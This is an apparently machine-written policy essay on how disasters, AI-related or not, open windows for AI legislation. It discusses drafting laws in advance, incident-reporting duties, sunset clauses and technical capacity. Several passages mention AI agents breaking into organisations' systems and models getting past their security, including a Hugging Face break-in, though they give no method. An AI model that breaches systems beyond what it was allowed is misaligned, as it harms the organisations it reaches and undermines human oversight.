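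Within Britain, however, WannaCry led the government to centralise its response to cyberattacks. The five conditions concern treaties, so they can't predict changes in domestic law or administration. In the comparison, Three Mile Island counts as a failure because no treaty followed, but it led to major reforms at the US nuclear regulator, covering operator training and emergency planning. Congress can pass an AI law without cross-border harm or a trusted international agency.

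Conditions look unfavourable for an international agreement on AI. No organisation has the expertise and trust that the IAEA had in 1986, and the American and Chinese governments see each other as rivals. The cause of an AI disaster might also be disputed, since investigators would have to decide how much to blame the model, the company that deployed it and the person who used it.

### If an AI disaster comes first

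Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster opens a policy window for 6 months and that a good AI bill takes 18 months to draft. Drafters who begin on the day of the disaster will have finished a third of the bill when the window closes. To have it ready in time, they would have to start at least a year before the disaster, without knowing when it will happen.

Policy windows vary widely in length. The Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after 9/11, while the law on reporting cyberattacks came more than a year after the SolarWinds hack. The window after the Hugging Face break-in seems to have been short. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress on OpenAI's behalf to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window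 is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November elections was almost gone.

After an AI disaster, legislators are most likely to pass proposals they are already negotiating. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws. Congress, frightened by a disaster, might therefore pass the strongest federal rules yet and cancel the only binding state rules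 in the same bill.

Even a finished bill needs a favourable political mood to pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus in mid-September and that President Trump opposed regulation. The new Congress is more willing to regulate, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any rules would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, and sees the veto as a reason for Congress to pass a modest law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a stronger law would probably need a disaster bad enough to change the minds of the president or many members of his party.

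Some people fear what Congress would do in such a mood, and they usually cite the Patriot Act. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed renewing the law, recounts in *PATRIOT Act* that the attorney general gave Congress a week to pass the bill unchanged and warned that legislators could be blamed for the next attack. Russ Feingold was the only senator to object when the Senate leadership tried to pass it without debate or amendment. The House approved it by 357 votes to 66. According to Bridge Initiative's *Factsheet*, legislators had introduced the final bill three days before it became law.

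Preparation doesn't guarantee a good law. Many of the Patriot Act's provisions were older proposals that had already drawn heavy criticism. Preparation also helps people whose plans have little to do with the disaster. In 2003 the Bush administration invaded Iraq, which had played no part in 9/11 but had been a target of some officials for years. Similarly, a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot could lead to government monitoring of everyone's conversations with AI, but no new rules on training more powerful models.

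The kind of disaster would also affect which law passes. According to Bracy, a speaker at a June 2026 conference observed that the biggest shock isn't always the one that brings regulation. The panel discussed cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure and harm to children, and another panellist said society had very little tolerance for harm to children. The first big AI law to follow a scandal may therefore concern teenagers and chatbots. A financial collapse could also prompt legislation. Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026) summarises a paper in which Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University warns of a crash in AI investment, after which Congress would shelve broad reforms for quicker ones. Legislators could learn about banks from such an AI disaster without learning anything about AI safety.

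A law that follows an AI disaster is more likely to reach biological risks than nuclear ones. After Chernobyl, Fukushima and mad cow disease, concern and new rules in Europe spread mostly to dangers that had something in common with the original one, and AI could help people make biological weapons. New York's law already defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

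In September OpenAI also endorsed a Californian bill that would require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen orders. Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed the bill by then, so concern about AI produced new support for biosecurity in this case, but not a new law. The screening would also help against people who don't use AI. It would do nothing about a natural pandemic, and nobody seems to have a proposal ready that would use an AI disaster to reduce the risk of a deliberate nuclear war.

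### If another disaster comes first

The next disaster may have nothing to do with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrelated shock has a 10% chance each year of taking over the political agenda. A two-year plan to pass an AI law would then have a 19% chance of being interrupted (1 − 0.9²), and a five-year plan would have a 41% chance.

The 10% roughly matches recent experience. In the 25 years from 2001 to 2025, 9/11, the financial crisis and COVID-19 each dominated American politics for months, or about 12% a year. Counting major wars would raise the figure.

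Splitting the plan into two laws that take a year each leaves the chance of an interruption at 19%. But if the shock arrives in the second year, the first law is already in force, whereas a single comprehensive bill would not yet have passed.

A bill can survive an interruption caused by a disaster in another domain. Most policy areas in the Bundestag probably received no fewer proposals during COVID-19 than before, and most American policy subsystems carried on after 9/11. However, AI may be more vulnerable to interruption than established fields such as earthquake safety, because federal oversight of advanced AI consists mostly of a voluntary review and a small technical centre, and a president can change either without a vote. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, reports that the centre's predecessor had a budget of 10 million dollars in 2024.

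Wars and recessions would probably draw more attention away from AI governance than epidemics or earthquakes would, since Jennings and colleagues found that governments narrow their agendas most to deal with the economy and security. A war could also make AI itself more dangerous. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that disasters make conflict between countries more likely, and that conflict leads governments to race for powerful technology, as it did with nuclear weapons. The essay also considers two ways disasters might help. A poorer world might develop AI more slowly and have more time to think, and a common danger can bring rivals together, though the essay calls the second idea extremely speculative.

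A disaster in another domain could help AI legislation. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the act's general wording covered AI. Supporters of AI rules could prepare for the next pandemic or blackout by drafting short provisions that would fit into an emergency bill, such as a duty on AI companies to help investigators.

### Drafting in advance

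Nobody knows which kind of disaster will come first, so the most useful measures are those that would help whichever it is. Drafting laws and treaties in advance takes few resources and has worked for both. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of an American-led proposal to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators. It was ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to add such a phase-out to the Montreal Protocol. They recommend settling a treaty's main obligations beforehand and writing the rest as separate parts, so that negotiators can choose those that suit the crisis.

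Publishing a draft early also gives opponents time to find its mistakes. This is only a partial safeguard, since critics objected to the Patriot Act's older provisions before 9/11 and Congress still passed those provisions afterward. A draft also goes out of date quickly when the technology changes every few months, so somebody has to keep revising it.

### Reporting duties

Laws already in force don't depend on a new policy window. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law starts the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). All three require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for a report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), while New York allows 72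 hours, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes such transparency as the right place to start, since the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

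Reports filed promptly would help establish what caused a disaster, which is one of the five conditions. They would also keep reaching officials while Congress was busy with a war or an epidemic. But New York's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so they will inform regulators without alerting voters. Officials elsewhere may not see them either, although *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that New York could pass them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

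The bigger weakness is in the definitions. Under New York's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it wouldn't have met that test, though it might have met another part of the definition. Europe has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. A rule that covers only deaths would leave out near misses that could warn officials of a disaster.

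A very broad reporting rule has drawbacks. Gailmard and colleagues warn that vague duties could flood regulators with poor reports or discourage companies from reporting at all. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Break-ins by AI agents could reasonably be on the mandatory list even if nobody is hurt. Lehane says that OpenAI already supports a duty to notify an organisation when a model gets past its security and materially accesses its systems.

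### Review and expiry clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, argues that such clauses suit emergencies because legislators may accept bolder powers if they know when those powers will end.

The Patriot Act shows how much to expect from sunset clauses, which guaranteed a debate every few years but changed little. They forced Congress to review some of the surveillance powers in 2005, and a new expiry date brought three of them back for review in 2009, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. But Congress renewed the law in 2006 "with little reform", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Some provisions lapsed in 2015, and Congress soon restored them. They expired again in 2020, yet EPIC says that law enforcement agencies have kept most of the powers the Act gave them.

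If safety rules come up for renewal in the year of an unrelated disaster, Congress may let them lapse simply because it is busy. Emergency powers over citizens should therefore probably expire by default, while safety duties on companies should continue unless legislators vote to end them, with a compulsory review every year or two. The June draft in Congress would let its override of state laws expire after three years. That would limit the damage if the federal rules turned out to be weak, though three years is a long time in AI.

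Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* examined eight EU digital laws and found that they already contain many review clauses and powers to update the rules without a new law. It questions whether legislators can foresee what AI will do, and notes that the European Commission had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before the AI Act passed. A review clause helps only if the reviewers have new evidence, so it works best alongside reporting duties.

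### Capacity that serves several risks

When governments lack people who understand a new danger, they tend to overreact or do nothing. Lawfare makes this argument about Mythos, warning that if the administration doesn't build up its technical staff and its ability to test models, the next jump in capabilities may leave it to choose between a crackdown and accepting the model's effects. The article names biological threats as one of the shocks to prepare for.

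Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had only recently opened when WannaCry struck, but its technical reputation allowed it to coordinate the response. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI security institutes to have a similar role, with legal authority to act in a crisis, agreed conditions for using it, and direct lines to their counterparts abroad. Much of this would be useful whichever kind of disaster came first, since officials need the same skills to trace an attack on a hospital network whoever is behind it.

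This capacity is worth having even if no AI disaster occurs, which makes it easier to defend to legislators who doubt the danger. But legislators tend to cut it when fear fades, as they did with American hospital preparedness after the anthrax letters. Leaders can also redirect it towards whichever danger frightens them most, as happened to FEMA after 9/11. A law that sets minimum spending and staffing for each kind of risk would make it harder to cut or redirect this capacity, though it would also leave officials less freedom to move people in an emergency.
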